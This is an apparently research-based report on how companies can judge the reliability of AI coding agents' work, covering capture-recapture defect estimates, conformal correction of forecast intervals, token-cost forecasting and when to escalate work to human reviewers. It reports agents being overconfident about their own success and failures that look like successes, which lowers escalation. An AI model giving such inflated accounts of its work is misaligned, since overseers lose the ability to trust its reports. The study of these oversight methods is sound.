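El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a version by Chapman that reduces bias in small samples and still gives an answer when the reviewers have no defects in common. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common:

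estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the billing migration, this is 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4. The reviewers have found 16 different defects, so about 3.4 remain. The usual formula for the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)² × (m + 2))

This gives a variance of 8.8, or a standard deviation of 3.0. A 95% interval based on the normal distribution runs from 13.6 to 25.2, but the total can't be less than the 16 defects already found, so the interval becomes 16 to 25.

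Treating the number of remaining defects as lognormal avoids the impossible values and gives an interval of about 17 to 31. The upper bound matters most to the engineer, and here it depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, tested lognormal intervals on data from two inspection experiments and worked out when to trust them.

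### Tests against known defects

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to software inspections in the early 1990s, to help teams decide whether to inspect a document again. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. That is a weak test, because inspectors who miss a defect have no reason to doubt a low estimate.

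*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six ways of estimating how many defects a document contains. NASA professionals had individually inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, and the study combined their results into hypothetical teams. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough, by a standard that allowed a typical error of up to 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, the best of the more stable estimators was typically 27% too low, and another estimator once gave 15 times the true number.

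Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reached a similar conclusion in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors checking documents with 30 defects, under 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill. In each simulated inspection, the document needed another inspection if, by the Chapman estimate, the pair had found less than 57% of the defects. The table compares decisions made this way with two fixed rules.

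| Share of defects each inspector finds | Share the pair finds | Typical error of estimate | Correct decisions: estimate | Correct: never re-inspect | Correct: always re-inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 92% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 70% | −3% | 82% | 91% | 9% |
| 30% | 51% | −13% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| 18% | 33% | −33% | 62% | 0% | 100% |
| 72% of the easy third, 8% of the rest | 41% | −53% | 2% | 0% | 100% |

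El Emam and Laitenberger compare the estimate mainly with never re-inspecting, because that is the usual practice. In one survey they cite, over half of the respondents at Hewlett-Packard had never re-inspected anything. Averaged over all 48 combinations, following the estimate gives the right decision 47% of the time, compared with 24% for never re-inspecting. But always re-inspecting would be right 76% of the time, because most of the simulated inspections were poor.

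The engineer can't re-inspect everything, so the estimate needs to put the worst migrations at the top of the list, but it can put them at the bottom. In one combination, the pair typically found 2 of the 30 defects, and the typical estimate of the total was also 2. A trigger based on the estimated number of remaining defects would put that document last.

Researchers seem to have tested capture-recapture far more than software teams have used it. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software research evaluated estimators, and it called for more experience of applying them.

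### Shared blind spots

In the last row of the table, both inspectors find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones. Together they find about 12 of the 30 defects. Because their lists overlap so much, the typical estimate of the total is 14, which implies that about 2 defects remain when the actual number is about 18.

The size of this error follows from how much defects differ in difficulty. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of finding a given defect, but p varies from one defect to another. The chance that both find it is p². The average of p² is larger than the square of the average p by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. The overlap is therefore larger than independent reviewers would produce, and the estimate shrinks by the same factor:

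estimated total ≈ true total / (1 + CV²)

In the last row of the table, CV is 1.03, so the formula predicts an estimate of about 49% of the true total. The simulation gave 47%.

We can also describe the problem using the correlation between two reviewers' results. If each reviewer finds a share p of the defects and their results have a correlation of ρ across defects, the estimated total is about p / (p + ρ × (1 − p)) times the true total. Suppose the code has 20 defects, each reviewer finds half of them, and ρ is 0.3. Together the reviewers find 13.5 defects on average, and the estimated total is 15.4. The estimate therefore implies that 1.9 defects remain when the true number is 6.5, so even this modest correlation leads to an underestimate of about 70%.

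Two AI reviewers could easily be more alike than that, especially if they are the same model with the same prompt. The table shows three possible results for the company's services.

| Service | First reviewer | Second reviewer | In common | Found in total | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 19.4 | 16 to 25 |
| Login | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 to 12 |
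| Reporting | 12 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 70.5 | 21 to 138 |

For the login service, the reviewers give identical lists, so the interval has no width. If neither reviewer notices missing permission checks, the service with the worst defect has the narrowest interval in the batch. For the reporting service, the lists hardly overlap, perhaps because one reviewer looked for security problems and the other for slow pages. In that case, the estimate is far too high. An engineer who sorts the services by interval width would be sorting them largely by how similarly their reviewers work.

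Models from different developers are a better choice than two copies of one model, but they still make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. A company can't use these figures directly in the formula above, because they measure how often wrong answers match, while capture-recapture depends on how often two reviewers miss the same defect. To measure how often both models miss a defect, the company needs a list of defects that doesn't come from either model.

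A human reviewer can provide part of that list. Suppose an AI reviewer checks all twenty migrations and an engineer checks a few chosen at random. The engineer finds 10 defects, 6 of which the AI also found. The AI's detection rate is then about 60%, so a service where it found 9 defects probably has about 15. Because the rate is based on only 10 defects, it could be anywhere from 31% to 83%, which would put the service's total between 11 and 29. The estimate is too low if the engineer and the AI overlook the same things, but they are less likely to do so than two copies of one model. More AI reviews would not narrow the range much, because its width depends mainly on how many defects the engineer has found.

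### Inspectors' own judgments

A much simpler method is to ask a reviewer what share of the defects they have found. If they have found 15 and answer 75%, the estimated total is 20. Unlike an estimate from the overlap between two lists, this one can allow for defects that are hard for everyone to find, for example if the reviewer knows that one file was confusing.

In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) had 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom each inspect one of three modules with a checklist and then estimate the share of defects they had found. The modules had between 8 and 11 known defects. The median error in the total number of defects implied by the engineers' estimates was zero. A quarter of the estimates were at least 25% too low, and a quarter were at least 21% too high. Accuracy was not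 significantly related to the engineers' experience with the language or the type of product.

The decision depends on the number of remaining defects, and the percentage errors are larger for that number than for the total. If a module has 10 defects and the engineer has found 5, an estimated total that is 25% too low implies 2.5 remaining defects instead of 5, which is a 50% error.

El Emam and colleagues report that decisions based on these estimates were almost never worse than never re-inspecting, and far better when the required quality was high. The size of that improvement is misleading because they divide the gain in accuracy by the accuracy of never re-inspecting. If never re-inspecting is right for only 1 engineer in 30, a perfect method scores 29, but always re-inspecting scores 28. The errors in the estimates are better evidence that the method works.

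A 1985 study by Selby, cited by El Emam and colleagues, also provides some evidence on ranking. People estimated the share of faults they had found in a program, and their estimates had a correlation with the actual share of 0.57 overall and 0.79 among those who had read the code instead of running tests. These correlations are much stronger than any between range width and error in the industrial projects, though they measure something different. It may be worth asking an AI reviewer to estimate the share of defects it has found as well as to give a range, and then checking which answer better identifies code with remaining defects.

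The Bosch engineers gave only single percentages, so the experiment doesn't show whether an inspector who is unsure of the number is also more likely to be wrong about it. El Emam and colleagues suggest asking for a distribution in future work.

### What counts as the true number

All of these error figures depend on a list of defects that may be incomplete. At Bosch, experienced developers planted defects in the modules, and the researchers added the real defects that participants found to the list. Any defect that nobody planted or found is still missing, so an estimate that matches the list exactly may be too low.

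Even the defects on the lists are hard to count. Two reviewers can describe the same defect differently or notice it in different places, so Briand and colleagues used lists that two people had checked for duplicates. If the company overlooks one match in the billing example, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate of remaining defects rises from 3.4 to 5.8. False alarms can also raise the estimate. If 3 of the first reviewer's 12 defects are not real and the second reviewer didn't report them, the estimate should be 1.7 instead of 3.4. This could be a serious problem with AI reviewers that report many doubtful issues, because someone has to check each one before the formula can be used.

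In 1972, Mills proposed planting a known number of defects to estimate how many real ones there are, a method that also works with a single reviewer. If the company plants 10 defects in the billing code and the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 12 real ones, the detection rate is 80% and the estimated total of real defects is about 15. However, Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are usually easier to find. If the reviewer found only half of the real defects, the true total is 24.

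To test an agent's defect intervals fairly, the company could take old migrations whose defects came to light in months of use and restore the code to its original state. The agent would give a 90% range for the number of defects in each migration, and people who hadn't seen the ranges would also inspect all of the code. They would have to inspect every migration equally carefully, because if they looked harder where the range was wide, they would find more defects there, and the widths would seem to predict defects even if they carried no information.

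## Correcting stated intervals with records of past errors

A company that has recorded its agent's past forecast errors can correct the next forecast without changing the agent. The usual method, conformal correction, widens intervals by an amount computed from those errors.

### The correction step by step

Suppose the agent has finished 19 migrations and, before each, gave one forecast of its running time. The company wants an upper bound that the next migration has a 90% chance of staying under. The company subtracts each forecast from the actual time, sorts the 19 errors and adds the 18th smallest to the new forecast. If that error is 42 minutes, a 30-minute forecast gets an upper bound of 72 minutes.

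The company uses the 18th error because the error on a new task that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The new error exceeds the 18th old error only if it takes one of the last two places, a 2 in 20 chance. With n past tasks and an allowed miss rate of α, the rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If the rank is larger than n, the method gives no finite bound. A 90% bound therefore requires at least 9 past tasks, and a 99% bound at least 99.

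Adding 42 minutes makes little sense for a 5-minute forecast or a 5-hour one. Dividing each actual time by its forecast works better for tasks of different sizes. Suppose the 19 ratios, in order, are:

0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, **2.4**, 5.0

The 18th smallest ratio is 2.4, so the 30-minute forecast again gets a bound of 72 minutes, but the 5-minute forecast gets 12 minutes and the 5-hour forecast gets 12 hours. This is the additive method on a logarithmic scale, since multiplying a forecast by 2.4 adds ln 2.4 = 0.875 to its logarithm.

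For an interval from L to U, Epstein and colleagues measure how far each past outcome y fell outside:

score = max(L − y, y − U)

On a logarithmic scale, the score becomes max(ln(L/y), ln(y/U)). If the 18th smallest score is ln 1.5, the company divides the lower bound by 1.5 and multiplies the upper bound by 1.5, so the billing interval of 40 to 150 minutes becomes 27 to 225. The score is negative when the outcome falls inside the interval, so the same method can narrow intervals that are too wide.

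The guarantee holds for any forecaster, even one that guesses, as long as the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new tasks is equally likely. But it applies only to average coverage across tasks. If 15 of the 20 migrations are routine and have 98% coverage, and the other 5 change a database and have 66%, average coverage is 90%. The guarantee doesn't provide a reliable bound for the database migrations, which is where the engineer would most want one.

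### Corrections that change the order of tasks

A uniform correction fixes a trigger based on the upper bound. In the earlier example, only shipping (130 minutes) and archive (110) had upper bounds over the 90-minute window. If past errors show that upper bounds should be 1.3 times as high, inventory rises from 80 to 104 minutes and search from 70 to 91, so the trigger flags them too. But as with the earlier rescaling, the order by width stays the same, so a trigger based on width would still pick the catalogue service first.

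Adding the same number of minutes to every upper bound can reorder tasks sorted by ratio, but only because it changes the ratio more for short tasks. It adds no information about which forecasts to distrust, so a company should apply the correction on the same scale it uses for sorting.

To change the order usefully, the correction has to depend on the task. The simplest way is to calculate a separate factor for each group of tasks. Suppose upper bounds need a factor of 1.2 for routine migrations and 3 for database migrations. A routine interval of 30 to 75 minutes becomes 30 to 90, and a database interval of 40 to 80 becomes 40 to 240, so the database migration's interval was the narrower of the two and is now the wider. The order within each group stays the same. Each group needs its own 9 past tasks.

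*Quantile regression* replaces groups with a model that predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles from features of the task, such as the number of files. Another option is to train a model to predict the size of the error, divide each past error by its predicted size, and take the usual quantile of the ratios. If that quantile is 1.8, services with predicted errors of 10 and 50 minutes get margins of 18 and 90 minutes.

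*SCALES* (2026), which describes a pipeline for evaluating language models, uses this kind of scaling. The intervals widened steadily as the researchers flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the bits in the pipeline's inputs. This shows that the pipeline gives wider intervals for unfamiliar inputs, but not that its predictions have larger errors when the intervals are wider.

### Ranges built from past errors

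Software researchers Jørgensen and Sjøberg apply nearly the same method to human estimates in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*. They group similar past projects, sort their estimation errors and apply the outer percentiles to the new estimate. Under their error measure, an estimate three times too high is as wrong as one three times too low, and projects sort in the same order as they would by the ratio of actual to estimated effort. If 90% of similar projects took between 0.67 and 2.5 times their estimates, a 100-hour estimate gets a range of 67 to 250 hours.

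They tested this on 145 tasks in four groups, divided by size and by whether an expert or a formal method had produced the estimate. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort for 85% of the tasks, and the 60% ranges for 58%. When they assumed normally distributed errors instead, the 60% ranges contained the actual effort for 81% of the tasks, so those ranges were much too wide.

In an experiment, 13 professionals also gave 90% ranges for the effort spent on ten completed tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. The comparison uses the last five tasks.

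| Source of the range | Nominal level | Coverage | Typical width ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professional's own judgment | 90% | 68% | 1.3 |
| The professional's past errors | 90% | 82% | 2.8 |
| The same, at a lower level | 73% | 68% | 1.7 |
| A regression model's past errors | 90% | 80% | 1.6 |

The regression result is based on only five ranges, so 80% means four out of five. The 82% was also partly luck, because each range used between five and nine past errors, and even the full span of nine errors contains the next one only 80% of the time on average.

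Reminding people of past errors works less well than using those errors to correct their intervals mechanically. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams estimate the same project and told nine of them to first recall how wrong estimates for similar projects had been. On average, those nine recalled that 14% of such projects had taken more than twice the estimate. Yet the reminder made their ranges narrower. Their minimums averaged 88% of the estimate, against 71% for the other teams, and their maximums averaged 146%, against 150%. A company should be cautious about just pasting an agent's past errors into its prompt, and should let software correct the intervals.

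### Predictors that never ask the agent

TokenCast, the forecaster that Ouyang and colleagues compared with agents' own intervals, doesn't use the agent's estimates at all. Before a run, it relies mainly on the wording of the task. Later it also uses records of the calls so far. It divides the remaining work into segments and predicts three numbers for each: the calls it needs (n), the tokens it adds to the conversation (g), and the tokens it uses beyond rereading its starting conversation at every call (b). When segment B follows segment A, the combined value of b is:

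b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

The last term accounts for rereading. If segment A adds 20,000 tokens to the conversation and segment B then makes 15 calls, those calls read 300,000 extra tokens in total.

The researchers collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks and compared TokenCast with four other methods, including the agent's own forecast. TokenCast's average error was 14.5% lower than the strongest competitor's in each comparison, but this figure combines four very different forecasts.

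| Forecast | Average error reduction | Comparisons TokenCast lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task, before the run | −2.2% | 15 of 24 |
| One call, before the reply begins | 1.9% | 9 of 24 |
| One call, during the reply | 30.4% | 0 of 24 |
| Rest of the task, during the run | 27.8% | 0 of 24 |

Before the run, the agent's own median forecast was more accurate than TokenCast's in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. TokenCast's advantage comes from monitoring the run, and doing so after every call adds less than 0.03% to the duration of a typical 129-second run.

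Before the run, TokenCast's intervals scored much better than the agent's, but only TokenCast's had a conformal correction. If the sizes of the agent's misses follow an exponential distribution, moving both bounds outwards by 490,000 tokens would raise the agent's coverage to 90%. Its average interval score would improve from 3.33 million to about 1.96 million, closing about three-quarters of the gap to TokenCast's 1.55 million. If all the misses were overruns, moving only the upper bound would give a score of 1.47 million, slightly better than TokenCast's. For intervals given during the run, the same calculation gives the agent a score of 670,000 to 800,000, still worse than TokenCast's 574,000.

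Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded runs under seven token budgets. TokenCast stopped a run when the tokens already used plus a forecast of the rest exceeded the budget. Compared with letting runs reach the limit, this saved an average of 21% of the tokens (35% with the tightest budget and 8% with the loosest), and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved their tasks.

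*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses a conformal bound to decide whether an agent may make its next model call. A regression on prompt length predicts the call's token count, and the agent may make the call only if the corrected upper bound fits within the remaining budget. On about 21,000 held-out replies from public chat logs, a 95% bound based on the normal distribution covered only 92% of the actual costs. The conformal bound's coverage stayed within half a percentage point of its target at every level tested.

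This guarantee applies to single calls. If a migration makes 60 calls, each with a 95% bound, about three will exceed their bounds. Besanson proposes a forecast for a whole plan but hasn't built it, so the gate can't reject an expensive migration before it starts. In the main simulation, the budget was generous and the gate rejected nothing. The reported savings came from shorter prompts, cheaper models and a limit on repeated calls.

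### What the agent's own interval could add

A company with a good predictor might not need the agent's interval. To find out, it could fit the predictor to past tasks twice, with and without the agent's bounds as inputs, and compare the quantile losses on new tasks. Nobody seems to have published this test, although Ouyang and colleagues have both kinds of forecast for the same runs.

Before a run, the agent's forecast probably adds information to TokenCast's, because it is about as accurate and draws on different evidence. The agent can inspect the code, while TokenCast has only the task description. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 5% if the correlation is 0.8.

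Averaging the agent's estimate with TokenCast's helps less during a run. On SWE-bench with GPT-5.4, TokenCast's estimates of the remaining tokens were off by 80,000 on average, and the agent's by 126,000. If the two sets of errors have similarly shaped distributions and a correlation of 80/126 = 0.63, the best weighted average gives the agent's estimate no weight.

A more accurate average forecast also wouldn't show that the width of the agent's intervals helps rank errors. In the experiment with 13 professionals, the stated ranges were narrower than ranges based on past errors with the same coverage. Jørgensen and Sjøberg conclude that people use information about uncertainty more efficiently than the formal method does. But the individual estimates in their appendix suggest that the widths of the stated ranges were almost useless for ranking errors.

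When we compare the ranges that each person gave for the last five tasks two at a time, measuring both width and error as ratios, the wider range had the larger error in 62 of the 116 pairs without ties (53%, compared with 50% by chance). If we divide all 65 ranges into a narrow half and a wide half, the estimates in both halves were off by a factor of 2.0 on average. The narrow ranges contained the actual effort 52% of the time and the wide ones 82%, as we would expect if width had little to do with error. The past-error ranges may have been wider only because each one was based on so few errors.

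### Short logs, extreme runs and new models

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the logs the company might have had. With only 19 past tasks, there is an 8% chance that the company's actual log produces a bound that covers less than 80% of future tasks. Adding repeated runs of one migration doesn't reduce this risk much, because their errors are related. For the same reason, Besanson kept all replies from one conversation together when splitting the data into calibration and test sets.

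Even a correct bound doesn't limit how far a run can exceed it. In the list of 19 ratios, the largest is 5.0, but a run stuck in a loop could reach 30 without affecting the 90% bound. A company that worries about such runs needs a hard spending limit as well.

Changes to the agent are a bigger problem because past errors are then no longer exchangeable with new ones. On ProgramBench, for example, GPT-5.5 finished far sooner than it had forecast, so a correction learned from its errors would set nearly all of Claude Opus 4.8's upper bounds too low.

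TokenCast's results show that old records can lose their value when the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) or the type of task changes. When it was trained on runs in one harness and tested in another, its forecasts before the run had 4% more error than the median of past runs. Training in the new harness gave them 17% less error than the median. On a new type of task, its forecasts during the run had 47% more error than the agent's own, but 20 tasks of that type were enough to bring its error 15% below the agent's. These tests measured only the central forecasts, so the intervals' coverage could have suffered more or less. The agent's own estimate may therefore be most valuable just after the harness or type of task changes, when the company has few relevant records.

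A company could rerun about 20 old migrations before it switches models. It could also use *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the allowed miss rate after each result. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.2 points. When Besanson calibrated the bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones, coverage was 98.8% instead of 90%, which would have blocked calls unnecessarily. Adaptive updating brought coverage back to 90.0%, but over more than 29,000 replies, which is far more feedback than 20 migrations a day would provide.

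This method can also fail when changes are sudden. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied systems that release a model's answer only if its reliability score passes a threshold. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases, and none of seven step sizes for adaptive updating fixed this. When change was gradual, updating reduced violations from 60% to 4%. The failures are hard to interpret because the updating rule, as printed, lowers the threshold when errors are too frequent, which would release even more answers.

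### Runs that never show their cost

If the company stops a run or an engineer changes its plan, nobody learns how long the run would have taken. Suppose all 19 forecasts in the example were 30 minutes and the company stopped every run at 60. The three runs with ratios of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.0 would never finish. If the company deletes them from its records, 16 ratios remain, and the rule selects the largest, 1.8. The upper bound falls from 72 to 54 minutes, and its true coverage is about 80%.

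Recording the stopped runs as 60 minutes would also make the bound too low. The safe choice is to treat their ratios as infinitely large. The 18th smallest ratio is then infinite, so the company can't get a 90% bound from the log, but it can still get an 80% bound of 54 minutes. If the company had stopped runs only after 120 minutes, only the largest ratio would be unknown, and the 90% bound would still be 72 minutes. The stopping limit should therefore be well above the bound the company wants to estimate.

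A trigger based on width creates a worse gap, because it removes the runs with wide intervals from the log. The company would then calculate the correction from runs with narrow intervals and apply it to those with wide ones. Besanson's gate has a similar problem because it learns only from calls it has allowed. If its forecasts for one kind of call are too high, it may keep rejecting those calls and never get the results needed to correct the forecasts.

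Kotte proves a related limit for adaptive updating when feedback comes only from released answers. Kotte's updating rule counts each withheld answer as having no error, so if a system releases half its answers and 20% of those are wrong, the rule records an error rate of 10%.

One solution is to let a random fifth of the runs with wide intervals go ahead without a check beforehand and count each of them five times in the log. An engineer can still inspect the code afterwards without affecting the recorded running time. For defects, the log instead lacks true counts for code that nobody has inspected carefully, so correcting defect intervals requires random inspections of code that looked safe.

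### How much review an error limit requires

Correcting an interval doesn't improve the work it describes. Kotte calculates how many outputs a system must withhold to meet an error limit. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the limit for released outputs is α, then:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

This minimum assumes that every withheld output is wrong, so no method can do better. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and other settings. At strict error limits, the most successful of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of them, largely because the models made too many errors to begin with.

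Suppose 6 of the twenty migrations have a serious defect, and the company wants at most 10% of the unreviewed ones to have one. It must review at least (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 22% of the migrations, which rounds up to five. The engineer has time for four. Even if all four were defective, 2 of the remaining 16, or 12.5%, would still have a defect. If the ranking contains no information about defects, the only rule sure to meet the limit is to review everything.

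## Experiments and deployments that send uncertain work to a reviewer

No published study has run a randomised trial of using interval width to decide which work people review. Most of the triggers tested so far use a probability of success instead, and many send the work to a stronger model rather than a person. Companies that sell coding agents mostly interrupt people when the agent's next action looks dangerous. The evidence on success probabilities shows how well the main alternative to interval width works, and a few experiments show what happens once a person takes over.

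### Acting or escalating at a known cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models escalate when the costs favour it. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose in a second message whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

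The researchers varied the accuracy of the hint to estimate the hint accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. The prompts named no costs at this stage, so neither figure is a mistake, but a company that swapped one model for the other would see a very different number of escalations.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 4 Maverick were mostly overconfident, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly underconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred belief of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its belief ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.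 The method assumes that a model responds to its own belief as it does to an accuracy figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

The next test penalized a wrong action four times as heavily as an escalation. The table shows how often two of the models made the choice with the lower penalty.

| | Plain prompt | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 79% |
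| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

Training worked better than either change to the prompt. After Qwen3.5-9B learned to write out the calculation, it made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the hint, it made up accuracy figures and made the right choice only about 84% of the time. The training therefore taught it arithmetic that a company can do in ordinary software, but the company still needs to know how likely the agent is to be right.

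### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Coding agents are poor at judging whether an attempt at a task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that typically require changes to several files. Separate copies of the same models, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each run.

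These studies usually measure ranking with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
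| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the run, when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The margins of error are at least about ±0.12, so most of these figures are hard to distinguish from guessing. Suppose again that 6 of the 20 migrations have a serious defect. Four random checks would find 1.2 of them on average. If the estimates for good and bad runs follow normal distributions with equal spread, checking the four runs with the lowest confidence would find an average of about 1.7 defective migrations at an AUROC of 0.62 and 3.0 at 0.85.

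A drop in confidence during a run was no better as a warning. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by nearly the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Comparing predictions from several models did not help much either. Before the runs, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct.

Telling the estimator to look for bugs made it less overconfident but raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, which simple rescaling would do for free. For the other two models, estimates fell further for bad patches, though this difference could be due to chance. The written reasons may be more useful than the numbers. On one task, the ordinary estimator gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The estimator told to look for bugs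 gave it 25%, on the grounds that a later function would still omit the new field. The patch failed, and an engineer reading that explanation would have known where to look.

*Last Step Matters* found that agents' confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones much better at the end of a run than halfway through. On web-research questions, final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no confidence measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through. The researchers attribute the difference to changes of direction, which occurred in 87% of runs on one benchmark. Confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the result if the agent later abandons it. On command-line tasks, where agents change direction less often because their actions have lasting effects, the AUROC for three models was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

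Estimates made after the run were much worse on SWE-bench Pro than on the command-line tasks, which a migration resembles. This may be because the agent in *Last Step Matters* judged its own work and could run commands to test it, whereas the estimators in the other study could only read a finished patch. The command-line tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would make ranking easier. If access to test results is the main reason, the company should get its estimate from the agent that did the migration, after that agent has run the tests.

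When an agent finishes a run with low confidence, it can try again before a person is called in. The same researchers compared restarting finished runs that had low confidence with pausing the agent partway to rethink. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models and on all three research benchmarks.

Training can also improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step, and scored each answer against the outcome. On recorded runs of household, text-adventure and shopping simulations, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a formula that used only step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86, and matched or beat the trained model in two of the three simulations. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number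 and output length, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so training had added some information.

In live tests, the trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Identifying likely failures would be enough for an engineer choosing between services, but not for software deciding which of several attempts at the billing migration to keep.

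Other methods estimate success without asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does this for whole coding runs using token probabilities and hidden states, so its method can rarely be used with closed models.

### Handing over to a stronger model

A stronger model can take over more easily than a person can. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) tested a small coding model that can be replaced by a larger one while still writing its answer. Software uses the small model's token probabilities to update an estimate of its chance of success, and switches to the larger model when the estimate falls below a threshold. On 257 short Python tasks, the small model alone solved 62% and the larger one 81%. With a threshold of 50%, the software handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through the small model's answer, and the pair solved 75%.

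Letting the small model finish every answer first would have taken about 43% more tokens to reach that success rate. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model has nearly five times as many parameters. Early handover therefore takes less compute than late handover, but more than Shaikh's comparison with the small model alone suggests.

Two of the results should carry over to human reviewers. First, the large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so even a perfect trigger could have rescued only 56% of them. An engineer will also fail some of the tasks that the agent fails, for example when the instructions are wrong. Second, when 30% of the failures in a simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and the share of escalated tasks fell from 47% to 37%. A drop in escalations after a company changes its agent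 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved.

The timing carries over less well. In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model reports after each step whether it is making progress. If it reports no progress, a large model takes over for a few steps, or for longer if the small model keeps getting stuck. On Chinese-language web research, one pair of models answered 33.9% of questions correctly, compared with 34.6% for the large model alone and 18.3% for the small one. The pair was 1.36 times as fast as the large model. Switching between the two at random gave 22.3% accuracy. But the large model always handled the opening steps in *AgentCollab*, so the comparison with random switching doesn't isolate the value of the progress reports.

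An engineer who took over for a few steps would spend most of that time reading what had already happened. When the reviewer is a person, it would make more sense to wait until the agent has reported being stuck several times in a row, then hand over the rest of the task.

Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, trained a controller that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one, and cut costs by up to 30% on question answering. The controller has a statistical guarantee that its set of answers will usually include the right one, provided the models could have produced it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover questions that neither model can answer, which most need a person.

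### Sending uncertain items to people

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the company's plan. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, then tested rules that used the human answer when the model's confidence was low.

In the main result, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the people were right, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Routing by confidence achieved only about a twentieth of that gain, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

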